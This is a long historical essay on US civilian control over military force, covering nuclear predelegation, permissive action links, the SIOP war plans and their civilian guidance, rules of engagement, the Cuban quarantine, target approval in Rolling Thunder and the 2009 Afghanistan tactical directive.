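| Nuclear attack on the US, for retaliation | Yes, with every effort | The Soviet Union |
| Major assault on major US forces at sea or abroad | Yes, with every effort "consistent with the preservation of his command" | The attacking forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

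Commanders had the most freedom where a mistake would do the least harm. Bundy traced this to Eisenhower's belief that the decision was much less serious when the explosion would hit only military forces. The qualification in the last row gave commanders considerable freedom, since an officer about to lose his army could use nuclear weapons without continuing to try to reach the White House. It also covered conventional assaults. Burr points out that if Soviet-bloc troops had overrun American forces in West Germany with conventional weapons, the American commander in Europe could have been the first to use nuclear ones.

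The public and most of Congress knew little about these advance authorizations. According to Goodpaster's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, officials discussed in January 1960 how to keep a congressional committee from asking about them. During the 1964 election campaign, Johnson denied that commanders had any such authority. Bundy advised him to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson did not correct the record, the National Security Archive reports. Civilian control of predelegation was limited to a president and a few advisers.

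### Always and never

Political leaders want nuclear weapons to work every time they order their use, even after a surprise attack, and never to go off by accident or without authority. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, call this the always/never dilemma, because many measures that serve one aim endanger the other. For example, a bomber kept loaded with weapons on the runway can respond faster but is also easier to misuse. They add a third aim, much tighter civilian control than conventional weapons need, and measures that tighten this control can make the other two aims harder to reconcile.

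Predelegation favours "always", and its defenders can point to problems with the alternatives. The legal line of succession runs through the vice president, the leaders of Congress and the cabinet, most of whom would know little about the war plans and many of whom might be dead. If command instead passed automatically down the military chain, several people might each believe they were in charge as communications failed and recovered. A network able to survive every possible attack would be prohibitively expensive. Predelegation costs almost nothing, and it has a firmer legal basis because the president has already given the order.

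A commander who can act without the president must hold everything he needs to issue a valid launch order, so he can also make an unauthorized order look genuine to everyone below him. In January 1961 Bundy warned Kennedy that a commander facing a substantial Soviet military action might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative if he could not reach you". Curtis LeMay, then head of the Strategic Air Command, had told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw Soviet planes massing for an attack he would destroy them on the ground. The 1959 instructions did not allow such a strike, and LeMay had left the post by then, but his remark shows how far a commander's idea of self-defence could differ from the president's.

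Even a small risk of misuse adds up across several commanders and many years. Feaver and Geers put the number of commanders with this authority at up to seven. If each had one chance in a thousand of misusing it in a given year (an invented figure), the chance that at least one would do so within a decade would be about 7%. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, worried more about honest error. In January 1963 he argued that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and that only the president should decide how to respond to an apparent attack. Yet in March 1964 he recommended that Johnson approve the updated instructions, apparently because he had found no better way to ensure that the country could retaliate if an enemy killed the president.

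Secrecy also made predelegation less valuable as a deterrent. It discourages an enemy from trying to kill the president only if the enemy knows that retaliation would follow. But revealing too much would help the enemy find a way around the arrangement.

### Permissive action links

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered these locks for the nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those of American units. Members of Congress had visited bases in Europe and found American bombs on allied aircraft with only a few American guards. Before the locks, sentries and procedures had been the main protection against unauthorized use by an ally or a rogue crew.

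Officers objected that the locks could fail and that the codes would have to travel over the same communications that an attack would disrupt. Some also took the locks as a sign of distrust. Weapons in Europe got them during the 1960s, but the Strategic Air Command was slower to adopt them, and the Navy kept them off its submarine missiles because a submerged submarine might not receive a code. In the 1990s the Navy adopted a partial substitute, in which the launch order includes the combination to a safe that holds a key needed for launch. Bruce Blair, who had been a missile launch officer in the early 1970s, later wrote that the Strategic Air Command had set the unlocking codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that crews would never have to wait for them. The Air Force has denied this.

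The locks eased the conflict between Twining and Eisenhower because units could keep weapons nearby without being able to use them while someone else held the codes. But the locks could not make predelegation itself safe. Feaver and Geers note that predelegation is meant for the loss of all contact with political leaders and fails if a lock can block it, so the authorized commanders need the codes as well. The locks therefore restrained crews, allies and thieves but placed no new limits on the senior commanders.

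### Johnson's revision of 1968

By 1968 the standing orders for the president's death or disappearance were code-named Furtherance. They required a full nuclear attack on both the Soviet Union and China if the United States came under attack. According to the National Security Archive, this applied even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and regardless of which of the two countries, if either, had launched it. The orders were meant to guarantee a response, but they left no choice about what it would be, so the United States might have destroyed China in response to a Soviet attack.

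On 14 October 1968 Johnson's advisers unanimously proposed three changes. The orders would allow a response against one country or the other, a conventional attack would bring a conventional reply, and two documents would replace the single set of orders. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and other senior officers attended the meeting, and the National Security Archive has published notes of it. The officers had good reason to welcome these limits, which gave a surviving commander options that the old orders had denied him.

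Accounts differ on how long the predelegation lasted. Feaver and Geers cite reports that the United States planned to revoke some or all of it in 1976, but Blair's research indicated that it continued until at least the late 1980s. The 1998 Los Angeles Times article *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* cited unnamed sources who said that some elements still existed. The government has not publicly confirmed whether any remain.

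### The human role today

Current rules address a danger that Eisenhower did not have to consider, that software might take over part of the decision. In its 2022 statement of nuclear policy, the Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Because it includes "informing", the promise covers the assessment of a warning as well as the launch, but it does not forbid software that helps people make the assessment.

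In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement did not mention warning systems and included no means of verification.

Congress added a statement of policy to the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025, which became law in December 2024. The policy is that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. This is weaker than a prohibition because it sets no penalty and does not define how much a person must do, so an officer who turns a key after glancing at a screen for a few seconds might satisfy it.

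The firmest order to government agencies was in an October 2024 framework that accompanied Biden's national security memorandum on AI. It forbade them to use AI to remove the human from these nuclear decisions. Trump's memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, rescinded Biden's, so the prohibition has probably lapsed unless other rules preserve it. The rescission did not undo the act of Congress, the statement with Xi or the 2022 promise, but any administration can replace the promise without a vote.

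None of these texts would prevent predelegation, since a general who launches under advance instructions after the president's death is a human in the loop. McNamara's worry that a commander might mistake an accident for an attack applies as much to this general as it did to commanders in 1963. It may apply more if software has assessed the warning and the general has no time to check its assessment.

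## Civilian guidance and the nuclear war plans written under it

Predelegation settled who could fire if the president was dead or out of reach, but another document set most of the targets. From 1961 to 2003 this was the Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP, the American plan for general nuclear war. *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), the text of a Joint Chiefs of Staff briefing for Kennedy, describes it as a plan for the initial attack on strategic targets in the Soviet Union, China and their allies. Military staff chose the aim points and assigned the weapons under guidance written by civilians. For most of the Cold War, few civilians could compare the plan with the guidance.

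### From a directive to an aim point

In August 1960 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, ordered a single national target list and a single plan. The head of the Strategic Air Command organized a joint planning staff in Omaha to write them. By the mid-1970s civilian guidance reached this staff in four steps.

| Document | Who writes it | What it settles | How the meaning can change |
|---|---|---|---|
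| Presidential directive | National Security Council staff, for the president to sign | The purpose of nuclear strikes | Words such as "limited" have no number attached |
| Employment guidance, known as NUWEP | The defence secretary and his civilian staff | Types of target, damage sought, kinds of option | Officials turn purposes into percentages |
| Instructions to planners | The Joint Chiefs of Staff | Forces available and rules for using them | Officers add military conditions |
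| The SIOP | The planning staff in Omaha | Aim points, weapons and timing | Technical assumptions determine how many weapons each target gets |

In the 1974 NUWEP, civilian officials used Richard Nixon's directive to tell commanders to prepare attacks ranging from limited to major. The National Security Archive's *US Nuclear Weapons Posture During Cold War* (2020) includes the document.

A small change in the required chance of striking a target can greatly change the size of the force that planners in Omaha need. An official study completed under Eisenhower recommended enough bombers and missiles for a 75% to 90% assurance of striking each target, and in February 1960 he approved 75%. Suppose that each bomber has an even chance of getting through (an invented figure). Two bombers per target then give a 75% chance that at least one gets through. Three give only 87.5%, so a 90% requirement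 takes four, which doubles the force.

Planners also have to define damage. George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, criticised the first SIOP for sending redundant weapons and for damage criteria that ignored heat and fallout. A planner who counts only the blast will overestimate how many weapons a target needs and underestimate how many people they would kill. A planner can also follow civilian guidance to attack military targets exactly and still destroy a city, if one of those targets is an airfield beside it.

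### The policy paper that Kennedy never issued

The broadest civilian guidance of the period was the Basic National Security Policy, a presidential paper that set military, diplomatic and economic aims. Eisenhower's last version, from August 1959, placed "main, but not sole, reliance" on nuclear weapons. Kennedy ordered a revision in February 1961. In May, civilians in the Pentagon's Office of International Security Affairs, under Paul Nitze, produced a draft that placed the main reliance on non-nuclear weapons instead.

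The Joint Chiefs wrote their own draft in July. They feared Nitze's office would stop it, so they decided to have their chairman, General Lyman Lemnitzer, take it to McNamara in person. The draft called for military superiority and for forces that would try to keep a limited war non-nuclear but be ready to use nuclear weapons "when required". Nitze's office borrowed from it in a new draft on 28 July, but kept the emphasis on non-nuclear fighting and flexible operations under tight central control.

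A week later the Chiefs' strategic advisers objected in a talking paper, quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Volume VIII, National Security Policy*, that the civilian draft was "negative and inhibiting in nature". They thought it dwelt on controlling forces and avoiding casualties without comparable concern for combat effectiveness and the offensive. The Chiefs accepted civilian control, but wanted the policy to cover it "broadly and succinctly" and leave the details to technical plans. Officers wrote those plans, so they would have decided what control meant in practice.

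McNamara had already decided not to press the matter. On 17 July Henry Rowen, one of Nitze's deputies, told the White House that McNamara expected pressing it to produce only "six-eight weeks of arguing inside the Pentagon", which he did not want. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VIII* suggests that he may have been thinking of the Chiefs' opposition, and adds that the Berlin crisis was occupying the administration. But Nitze believed that the services regarded the new ideas about local war as an aberration and were citing the old policy, which the delay left in place, to justify resisting them.

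The State Department's planners, led from late 1961 by Walt Rostow, continued their work and by March 1962 had a draft of 285 double-spaced pages, which the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* summarizes. Under the draft, American forces would use nuclear weapons immediately in a general war, following decisions the president had already made and under his continuing control. The United States would not commit itself to striking first, but would not rule it out. Its conventional forces would be able to contain anything short of an all-out Soviet or Chinese attack without nuclear weapons, and their training would favour non-nuclear combat. If the country used a few nuclear weapons in a limited war, their main purpose would be to signal that it was willing to widen the war.

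The Chiefs' comments on this draft were mild. In *Memorandum From the Acting Assistant Secretary of Defense for International Security Affairs*, Rowen listed twelve and advised McNamara to accept ten, some with qualifications. The Chiefs wanted deterrence to rest on an evident ability to defeat the enemy. Rowen agreed but asked for some explanation of what "defeat" could mean after a nuclear war. His office also wanted the paper to indicate which nuclear decisions the president would keep and to affirm the legal chain of command through which officers would carry them out.

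A sharper dispute began in May, when the State Department added "tentative guidelines" on tactical nuclear weapons, those intended for use on or near a battlefield. The United States was to avoid commitments to produce these weapons or supply them to allies outside NATO until it had firm guidelines. The Chiefs opposed any ban on production. McNamara doubted that either side could keep a local nuclear war under control, and thought the armed forces had no workable doctrine for fighting one. Lemnitzer replied that they had both doctrine and training, but that nobody could choose targets in advance for a war of movement, as planners did for fixed sites in the SIOP. This was a fair objection to a target list, but Lemnitzer did not address McNamara's doubt about controlling escalation.

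The military also objected to the drafting procedure. By August 1962 Rowen was solely in charge of a study on when to start using nuclear weapons, and officers attended the weekly drafting meetings only as observers. In October a State Department official offered to show the Chiefs just the military parts of the latest draft. General Earle Wheeler, the army's chief of staff, said this would be like having the Book of Revelation without having seen Genesis, and the official agreed to send the whole text.

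McNamara liked the paper as general guidance, but he told General Maxwell Taylor in April that turning it into strict instructions would take more editing than it was worth. He therefore supported a text that would explain policy, but not one precise enough to check a war plan against.

The White House eventually dropped the paper. Bundy thought it too long and too doctrinaire, and by August 1962 he felt it "would never fly", according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the last months of drafting. By then, leaks had led to congressional hearings at which Rostow had to deny being soft on communism. Taylor, who became chairman of the Joint Chiefs that October, thought the policy should be unwritten, like the British constitution. He argued that a document acceptable to everyone would contain so many compromises that everyone could use it for his own ends. In January 1963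 Kennedy rescinded the 1959 policy and referred officials to existing statements by himself and his cabinet.

The Chiefs' objections therefore delayed the paper but were only one reason for its failure. They did want guidance, and in July 1963 they asked McNamara for a policy approved by both departments. They also drew up six questions for civilians to answer but never sent them. One was how many conflicts conventional forces should be able to handle at once. Another was whether planners should assume that the country would not fight a large ground war on the Asian mainland, where American troops were fighting two years later in Vietnam.

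### One plan becomes five

McNamara had more success with the war plan itself. The first version, SIOP-62, took effect in April 1961 and could send more than 3,000 weapons against over 1,000 aim points. That September, during the Berlin crisis, Taylor gave Kennedy a summary of a critique of the plan by Carl Kaysen, Bundy's deputy. Kaysen called it a "rigid, all-purpose plan" for use in its existing form whatever the circumstances. Leaders could change it only by withholding some of the planned strikes, and they could no longer do that for the bombers and missiles on alert once these had left. Kaysen estimated that carrying out the plan would lead to at least 16 million American casualties.

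Kaysen, a civilian, wanted an alternative to SIOP-62 for a war that grew out of a fight over Berlin. He proposed a surprise attack on Soviet nuclear forces by a small number of bombers, flying separately to avoid giving warning. According to a text declassified later, about 55 bombers would have attacked 88 aim points. The attack would have killed far fewer people than SIOP-62, but it was a plan for the United States to use nuclear weapons first.

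In March 1961 McNamara asked the Joint Chiefs for a doctrine that allowed controlled responses and pauses for negotiation. They answered in April that this was not feasible before the mid-1960s, because the country lacked adequate missile warning, protected command posts and forces that could safely wait in reserve. They warned that trying it sooner "could gravely weaken the current deterrent posture".

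McNamara kept pressing, and the Chiefs began to shift their position. In August they sent him differing views on guidance for the next plan, but agreed that the plan should let the president withhold attacks on China, Eastern Europe or government centres. Alain Enthoven, a civilian analyst, then wrote most of a new version of the guidance, and the Chiefs issued the final text on 27 October. According to the National Security Archive's *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill*, the planning staff responded with five alternative strikes, because McNamara wanted options other than attacking cities and industry. The new plan took effect in June 1962, 14 months after the Chiefs had said that controlled response was years away.

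They were partly right, because five very large strikes fell well short of a war with pauses for negotiation. Still, McNamara got a change in ten weeks of work on one plan, while two years of work on a comprehensive policy produced nothing. He needed only the Chiefs' agreement, and he gave the planners instructions they could turn into targets.

### NSDM-242 and limited options

Nixon received his SIOP briefing on 27 January 1969, a week after taking office. *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People* (Burr 2005) collects documents on the search for smaller options that followed. The title quotes Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, who called having no other option "the height of immorality". According to a memorandum in the State Department's documentary volume *National Security Policy*, there had been "no Presidential guidance" on planning for a nuclear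 conflict, and the Joint Chiefs had developed the only national options. This account overlooks Eisenhower's 1960 decision and understates McNamara's part, but Nixon's advisers evidently did not think civilians had produced the options they inherited.

Nixon signed National Security Decision Memorandum 242 (NSDM-242) in January 1974. He wanted limited strikes that could halt an attack while leaving the enemy a reason to stop. The United States would hold back enough weapons to threaten what the enemy still had. If the war escalated anyway, the aim would be to destroy the resources the Soviet Union needed to recover as a great power. In the NUWEP that April, James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, set a goal of destroying 70% of the industry needed for recovery.

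The planners delivered a new SIOP in January 1976, with major, selected, limited and regional options. Civilians had asked for smaller attacks, but the target list grew, from about 25,000 potential targets in 1974 to about 40,000 in 1980 by the strategist Desmond Ball's estimate. One weapon can cover several neighbouring targets, so this did not mean 15,000 more weapons. Part of the growth came from the guidance itself, which required planners to prevent economic recovery and therefore to list the factories, power stations and railways that recovery depends on.

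Kissinger and the planners understood "limited" differently. Fred Kaplan, a historian of nuclear strategy, wrote in *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983) that Kissinger asked for a limited option for responding to a Soviet invasion of Iran. Officers proposed firing nearly 200 nuclear weapons at military targets in the Soviet Union near the Iranian border. When he rejected that plan, they returned with one so small that he doubted it would accomplish anything.

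Jimmy Carter's staff noticed the same problem in 1977 while investigating White House procedures for a nuclear attack with little warning, which raised the question of what the president could order in reply. In *Our Nuclear War Doctrine*, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, told him that the options short of a full response "remain massive in both direct and collateral damage". Brzezinski then asked the Pentagon for a short statement of the country's nuclear doctrine and for advice on whether to keep NSDM-242, which Nixon had issued more than three years earlier. The Joint Chiefs of Staff replied with *Nuclear Weapons Employment Doctrine* (1977).

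One cause was incomplete follow-up to NSDM-242, which had ordered several further tasks, including better links between political leaders and planners and a presidential review of the finished plans. A memorandum in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1977–1980, Volume IV, National Security Policy* reported that these requirements had "never all been completely satisfied".

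### PD-59

Carter initially wanted far fewer weapons. *Forced Conversion* (Mini 2010) describes a meeting in December 1976 at which the president-elect asked the Joint Chiefs what it would take to reduce the arsenal to 200 missiles. The room fell silent, and because the Chiefs did not object, the incoming secretary of state concluded that they favoured the cut. Within hours, however, some of the officers present had told members of Congress about it.

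In July 1980 Carter asked for more nuclear options in Presidential Directive 59 (PD-59). He and his advisers had concluded that Soviet leaders might not believe a threat to destroy their cities in reply to a smaller attack, so he wanted plans that put more weight on striking Soviet military forces, leaders and command posts, and less on striking the economy. He also told planners to keep a secure reserve and to be able to design new strikes during a war as intelligence located new targets.

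Harold Brown, the defence secretary, issued a new NUWEP that October, but Ronald Reagan won the presidency the following month. The first full revision of the SIOP took effect in October 1983, after Reagan had issued his own guidance, so it is hard to say how much of the new plan was a response to Carter. The target list probably reached about 50,000 in the early 1980s, which suggests that the planners added military and leadership targets without removing many others. Designing strikes during a war required satellites, computers and communications that would survive an attack, and these would take years to build. No one checked the finished plan against PD-59 early on, and the most thorough comparison came only at the end of the decade.

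### The review of 1989–91

Dick Cheney became defence secretary in March 1989 and backed a review of the SIOP by Franklin Miller, a civilian in the Pentagon's policy office. Miller wanted to check whether the plan matched the guidance that presidents and defence secretaries had already issued, not to seek a new doctrine. To do that, he needed to see individual targets and the weapons assigned to them, details the planning staff had long kept from civilians. Kaplan's *The Bomb* (2020) gives the fullest account of what followed.

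Miller's team found that the planners had assigned 69 weapons to a single radar near Moscow. The planners had also targeted a tank army, the factory that built its tanks, the steel mill that supplied the factory and the mine that supplied the mill. Each target fitted some category in the guidance, but a war would be over long before the loss of an ore mine could affect a tank battle. The team also learned that the planning staff found targets for all the available weapons instead of calculating how many the guidance required.

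According to Kaplan, the team reworked the plan target by target and cut the number of weapons the plan needed from about 10,000 to 5,888. General Lee Butler, who took over the Strategic Air Command in January 1991, went through the targets himself. He later recalled that the plan had about 12,500 targets, and he became a forceful critic of it.

The review is good evidence that earlier guidance had failed partly because nobody compared the plan with it. The Warsaw Pact was collapsing at the same time, which would have removed many targets anyway, and Butler's support made resistance in Omaha much harder. But neither explains the 69 weapons on one radar, which were excessive by the planners' own standards whatever happened in Eastern Europe.

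Civilians could have examined the war plans sooner, but they had reasons to defer. Few of them had the clearances or technical knowledge to challenge Omaha's calculations, so the planners had what Aghion and Tirole would call real authority. Overruling officers could also cause political trouble. Mini found that members of Congress used the Joint Chiefs' frank testimony to block much of Carter's defence programme. In the official history *Council of War*, Rearden (2012) judges that the Chiefs' advice was as a rule "impossible to ignore". Miller had the support of Cheney and of the Chiefs' chairman, Colin Powell, so officers could not easily appeal over his head.

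### Adding options and the planners' objections

Civilians mostly added options to the war plans, except in the review of 1989–91. McNamara turned one plan into five, Nixon asked for limited strikes, and Carter wanted the ability to create new options during a war. None of them removed the all-out attack. The added options gave the president an alternative to doing nothing or killing tens of millions of people. They did not give commanders more operational discretion, because the president would choose among them. Critics of limited options argue that a president who has a small strike available is more likely to order one, and that it may not stay small. No country has tested either belief in a war.

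Planners had practical objections to small strikes. A bomber sent on one would not be available for the main attack, and even a false alarm could disrupt the force. Taylor noted in his summary for Kennedy that launching the alert bombers and recalling them would significantly weaken American capabilities for a time. Weapons that arrive together can also destroy one another, so the staff used timing sheets to keep each bomber and missile clear of the others' explosions. Adding or removing weapons meant checking the sequence again. The Chiefs argued in 1961 that a more complicated plan would take longer to execute. If an attack destroyed the command posts, the surviving crews might not know which plan to follow.

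The loss of weapons was probably the weakest of these objections. A strike with 50 weapons would have used less than 2% of the force in SIOP-62, and about 0.5% of the 10,000 weapons in the plan that Miller examined. Timing and communications were more serious problems in 1961, but they eased as computers improved and submarines gave the country a reserve it did not have to fire immediately.

Planners had much less control over how an enemy would interpret a small attack. Soviet officers who saw a few missiles on radar would have had minutes to decide whether more were coming, without access to the American guidance that defined the strike as limited.

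## Rules of engagement and the approval of targets

No president has carried out the nuclear war plans, but American forces fire conventional weapons every year, too often for civilians to plan each use. Civilians limit these weapons mainly through rules of engagement, which are orders stating when units may use force, against whom, and how much. The rules set some limits in advance and require case-by-case approval for some actions.

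### Writing and changing the rules

The American standing rules of 2005 treat self-defence separately from the mission. A unit commander always has the right and duty to defend the unit against a hostile act or a show of hostile intent. The rules define hostile intent as the threat of imminent force. "Imminent" need not mean immediate, so a ship's captain must judge what an approaching aircraft is about to do. The captains of the *Stark* and the *Vincennes* made opposite mistakes about this in the 1980s.

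Force for any other purpose depends on the mission rules, which operations officers and military lawyers draft together. They start from the aim of the operation and the law of war, list the encounters troops are likely to have, and check whether the standing rules cover each one. If they find a gap, the commander asks for a supplemental measure. The request goes up through the combatant command to the Joint Staff, and the defence secretary decides on the most sensitive measures or takes them to the president. By default, a commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless a higher authority has reserved or restricted it. Commanders may also tighten the rules for their own troops without asking permission, but the combatant command must tell the secretary if this restricts a measure the secretary approved.

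Suppose drones follow a destroyer for days without attacking it. The captain asks for permission to shoot down any that come within two miles. Until Washington answers, the ship can fire only in self-defence. Washington then grants permission for 30 days in one stretch of water, so the captain has limits set in advance and need not ask again about each drone.

In NATO operations, the alliance's governing council authorises rules from a numbered list, and each member can add its own restrictions. In Afghanistan this gave soldiers different rules for the same encounter. According to the US Department of Defense's *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2010), a joint study of US operations there, allied troops who faced hostile intent but no immediate danger had to act under two of the numbered rules, which required them to rule out harm to civilians first. American troops had a broader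 definition of an imminent threat, so they could treat the encounter as self-defence and fire without meeting all those requirements.

A commander who wants to avoid a limit therefore has a reason to call an attack self-defence. In September 2009 an airstrike on fuel trucks near Kunduz killed about 30 civilians by the joint study's count, and other counts are much higher. The International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, then redefined "troops in contact", a phrase commanders used when requesting air support. ISAF aimed to stop commanders from applying self-defence criteria where those criteria did not apply.

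### Execute orders and standing authority

An execute order starts an operation and names the commander responsible for it. Only the president or the defence secretary can authorise one, according to joint doctrine quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Military Given Secret “Execute Order” on Cyber Operations*. The order states the situation, the mission, what the commander must and must not do, and any departures from the standing rules of engagement. It can also direct a commander to be ready for a particular event and to act without calling Washington if it occurs. The operation continues until someone ends it or the mission succeeds, so an order written for one crisis can give commanders authority for years.

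*Ode To The EXORD* (Auchenbach, 2025), a study for the Washington research centre CSIS, reports that the Pentagon avoids revising execute orders for fear that civilians will use the revision to take authority away. Some counterterrorism orders therefore stayed in force after the enemy had changed, as did some cyber orders after the command structure had changed. Civilians responded by withholding permission for individual operations until several agencies had reviewed the plan. Officials called this "policy by CONOP", after the concept of operations that a commander submits. Some in the Pentagon then sought broader authorities to avoid the reviews.

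By this account, civilians turned an advance limit into case-by-case approval without rewriting the order, because revising it was difficult. Commanders resisted revision because they expected it to leave them worse off. The study bases this argument on these incentives and on what officials acknowledged, and does not measure how often commands resisted. Some civilians resisted too. Former officials admitted that several administrations had avoided putting verbal orders in writing, partly to escape questions from Congress.

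Auchenbach proposes reviewing all execute orders annually and setting expiry dates for those that respond to a crisis. With an expiry date, a commander who stays silent loses the authority instead of keeping it. The annual review would also give commanders less reason to fear being reviewed, because it would cover every order. But an authority might lapse while the people who should renew it are busy with another emergency.

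Many of the refusals that officers complain about come from other officers. Christopher Lamb, a former Pentagon official whose work Auchenbach cites, reviewed American operations from Vietnam to Iraq and found more micromanagement by the military than by civilians. In *Losing Small Wars*, Milburn (2021) describes firing mortars in northern Iraq to help Kurdish troops under mortar attack. An American one-star general in Erbil, who had to approve all coalition fire, objected because no Americans were under fire yet.

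### The quarantine of Cuba, 1962

The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to bomb the Soviet missile sites in Cuba and then invade. Kennedy chose a naval quarantine instead, to stop further weapons from arriving. His proclamation of 23 October listed the prohibited cargo, mainly missiles, bombers and their equipment, and left out oil. It allowed the navy to use force only in self-defence or if a ship ignored its directions after reasonable efforts to communicate them, and then no more than necessary. Kennedy and McNamara also decided how to treat individual ships.

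Admiral George Anderson, the chief of naval operations, thought running the quarantine was the navy's business. On the night of 24 October McNamara went to the navy's command centre and asked what the first ship would do if a Soviet vessel refused to stop. The best-known account is from the journalist Elie Abel, though Anderson later disputed parts of it. In Abel's account, Anderson held up the navy's manual, said the answer was in it, and suggested that McNamara go back to his office. McNamara replied that the quarantine was meant to send Khrushchev a message and that he did not want anyone to fire without his permission.

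No one fired on a ship. The Soviet vessels carrying missiles had already turned back. Kennedy let the tanker *Bucharest* through after the navy had identified it, and the first ship boarded, on 26 October, was the *Marucla*, a Lebanese-registered freighter carrying no weapons. Letting the tanker pass cost the navy no military advantage, since oil was not on the list of prohibited cargo, though it may have looked weak. Case-by-case approval was also unusually easy in this crisis because a freighter making 15 knots covers only 360 nautical miles in a day, which gave Washington hours to decide about each one.

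The greatest danger came from a procedure that McNamara had approved in advance, in which destroyers dropped practice depth charges to signal Soviet submarines to surface. The procedure looked harmless to the people who authorised it. Washington had told Moscow about the signals, but the submarine crews did not know what they meant. On 27 October the navy used the charges against B-59, a submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. One of its officers recalled decades later that the exhausted captain had ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo before others calmed him down. Tight control over freighters had not reduced this risk.

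Anderson did not get a second term as chief of naval operations and became ambassador to Portugal. In Feaver's terms, civilians had monitored him intrusively and then punished him mildly.

### Target approval for North Vietnam

The United States bombed North Vietnam from March 1965 through October 1968 in Operation Rolling Thunder. Admiral Ulysses S. Grant Sharp, who commanded U.S. forces in the Pacific from Honolulu, proposed targets. The Joint Chiefs passed them to Defense Secretary McNamara's civilian staff and the State Department, and President Johnson made the final choices, often at his Tuesday lunch. He and his advisers weighed the military value of each target against the danger to pilots, the likely civilian deaths and the risk of a wider war. In the first weeks, officials in Washington sometimes fixed the day of a strike and the number of aircraft. Later they approved targets in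 batches and gave pilots more freedom to attack traffic on roads and railways.

Limits set in advance also required pilots to get special permission to strike within 30 nautical miles of Hanoi or 10 of the port of Haiphong, and to stay out of a buffer zone along the Chinese border. China had entered the Korean War when American troops approached its frontier, and Johnson did not want it to intervene again.

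Sharp told a Senate subcommittee in August 1967, and later wrote in *Strategy for Defeat* (1978), that these controls had wasted the advantage of air power. Gradual bombing gave North Vietnam time to disperse its supplies and build air defences. For example, Washington had refused to let pilots attack the first anti-aircraft missile sites while they were being built, and in July 1965 a missile shot down an American fighter. Sharp wanted to strike the most important targets early and close Haiphong. The subcommittee agreed with him. McNamara replied that Johnson had by then authorised 302 of the 359 targets that the Joint Chiefs recommended, and that hitting the rest would not stop the flow of men and supplies to the south.

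In *The Limits of Air Power* (1989), the historian Mark Clodfelter, then an air force officer, accepted that civilian controls hampered the bombing of North Vietnam but denied that they caused its failure. Until 1968 the communist forces in South Vietnam fought mostly as guerrillas and were seldom in battle, so in 1967 they needed only about 34 tons of supplies a day from outside the south, which 14 ordinary army trucks could carry. Bombing could not cut supplies below that level, whoever chose the targets. Clodfelter also blamed the air force and navy for measuring success by the number of flights, and noted that bad weather hid targets for months each year.

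Sharp's supporters point to 1972, when Nixon mined Haiphong and gave commanders much more freedom. North Vietnam's offensive stalled that summer, and it signed a peace agreement the following January. Clodfelter answers that the war had changed. North Vietnam was now attacking with tanks and heavy artillery, which needed fuel and ammunition that bombing could cut off. Nixon wanted a way out of the war rather than a secure South Vietnam, and his dealings with Moscow and Beijing had made their intervention much less likely. American aircraft also had laser-guided bombs, which could destroy bridges that had survived years of attacks.

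The strikes on oil storage in the summer of 1966 come closest to a test. The Chiefs had pressed for them for months before Johnson agreed. The bombers destroyed most of the large storage tanks, but North Vietnam had already moved much of its fuel into drums and small dispersed sites, and its trucks kept running. Sharp could fairly say that the delay had spoiled the attack. An earlier attack would have destroyed more fuel, but Clodfelter's figure of 34 tons suggests that enough trucks would still have got through. Nobody can test Sharp's larger claim, that a sudden and unrestricted campaign in 1965 would have broken Hanoi's will. The limits did achieve one of their aims, which was to keep China from fighting the United States openly, although China sent several hundred thousand engineers and anti-aircraft troops to North Vietnam over the course of the war.

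### The 2009 directive in Afghanistan

A general, Stanley McChrystal, wrote the limit that has produced the most evidence. He took command of ISAF in June 2009, when President Hamid Karzai was threatening to restrict American operations because of civilian deaths. According to the joint study, air attacks accounted for 60% of the civilian deaths caused by US forces from 2007 to mid-2009. Incidents at or beside housing compounds killed an average of ten civilians, compared with one in other incidents.

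In his tactical directive of July 2009, McChrystal told commanders to allow air attacks on residential compounds, and other places where civilians were likely to die, only under specified conditions, which he did not make public. Commanders could still act in self-defence to protect their troops if they had no other effective option. A tactical directive states how the commander wants troops to use the freedom that the rules of engagement give them, but unlike those rules, it is not legally binding.

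Most of the directive repeated earlier ones. The Nation (2013), citing a military document, reported that three incidents in particular had prompted the series of directives. One was already in force in May 2009, when American aircraft bombed a village in Farah province. US Central Command (2009) found that three strikes by a B-1B bomber after sunset were lawful but did not follow all of its guidance, and that this had probably led to civilian casualties. McChrystal told the study team that "directives only get you so far". He raised the subject at daily briefings and questioned subordinates about it, and the team concluded that this emphasis had probably changed more than the new wording did.

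#### Effects on civilian casualties

Sarah Sewall of Harvard and Larry Lewis of US Joint Forces Command wrote the team's report, according to The Nation. The team visited Afghanistan in February and April 2010, interviewed troops and commanders, and analysed ISAF's casualty records. To allow for the quieter winter months, it compared the first half of 2010 with the first half of 2009. Civilian casualties from air attacks had fallen by about half, although ISAF had more troops and was fighting more often. Casualties from fixed-wing aircraft supporting ground troops had fallen by 73%, and those from helicopters by 30%.

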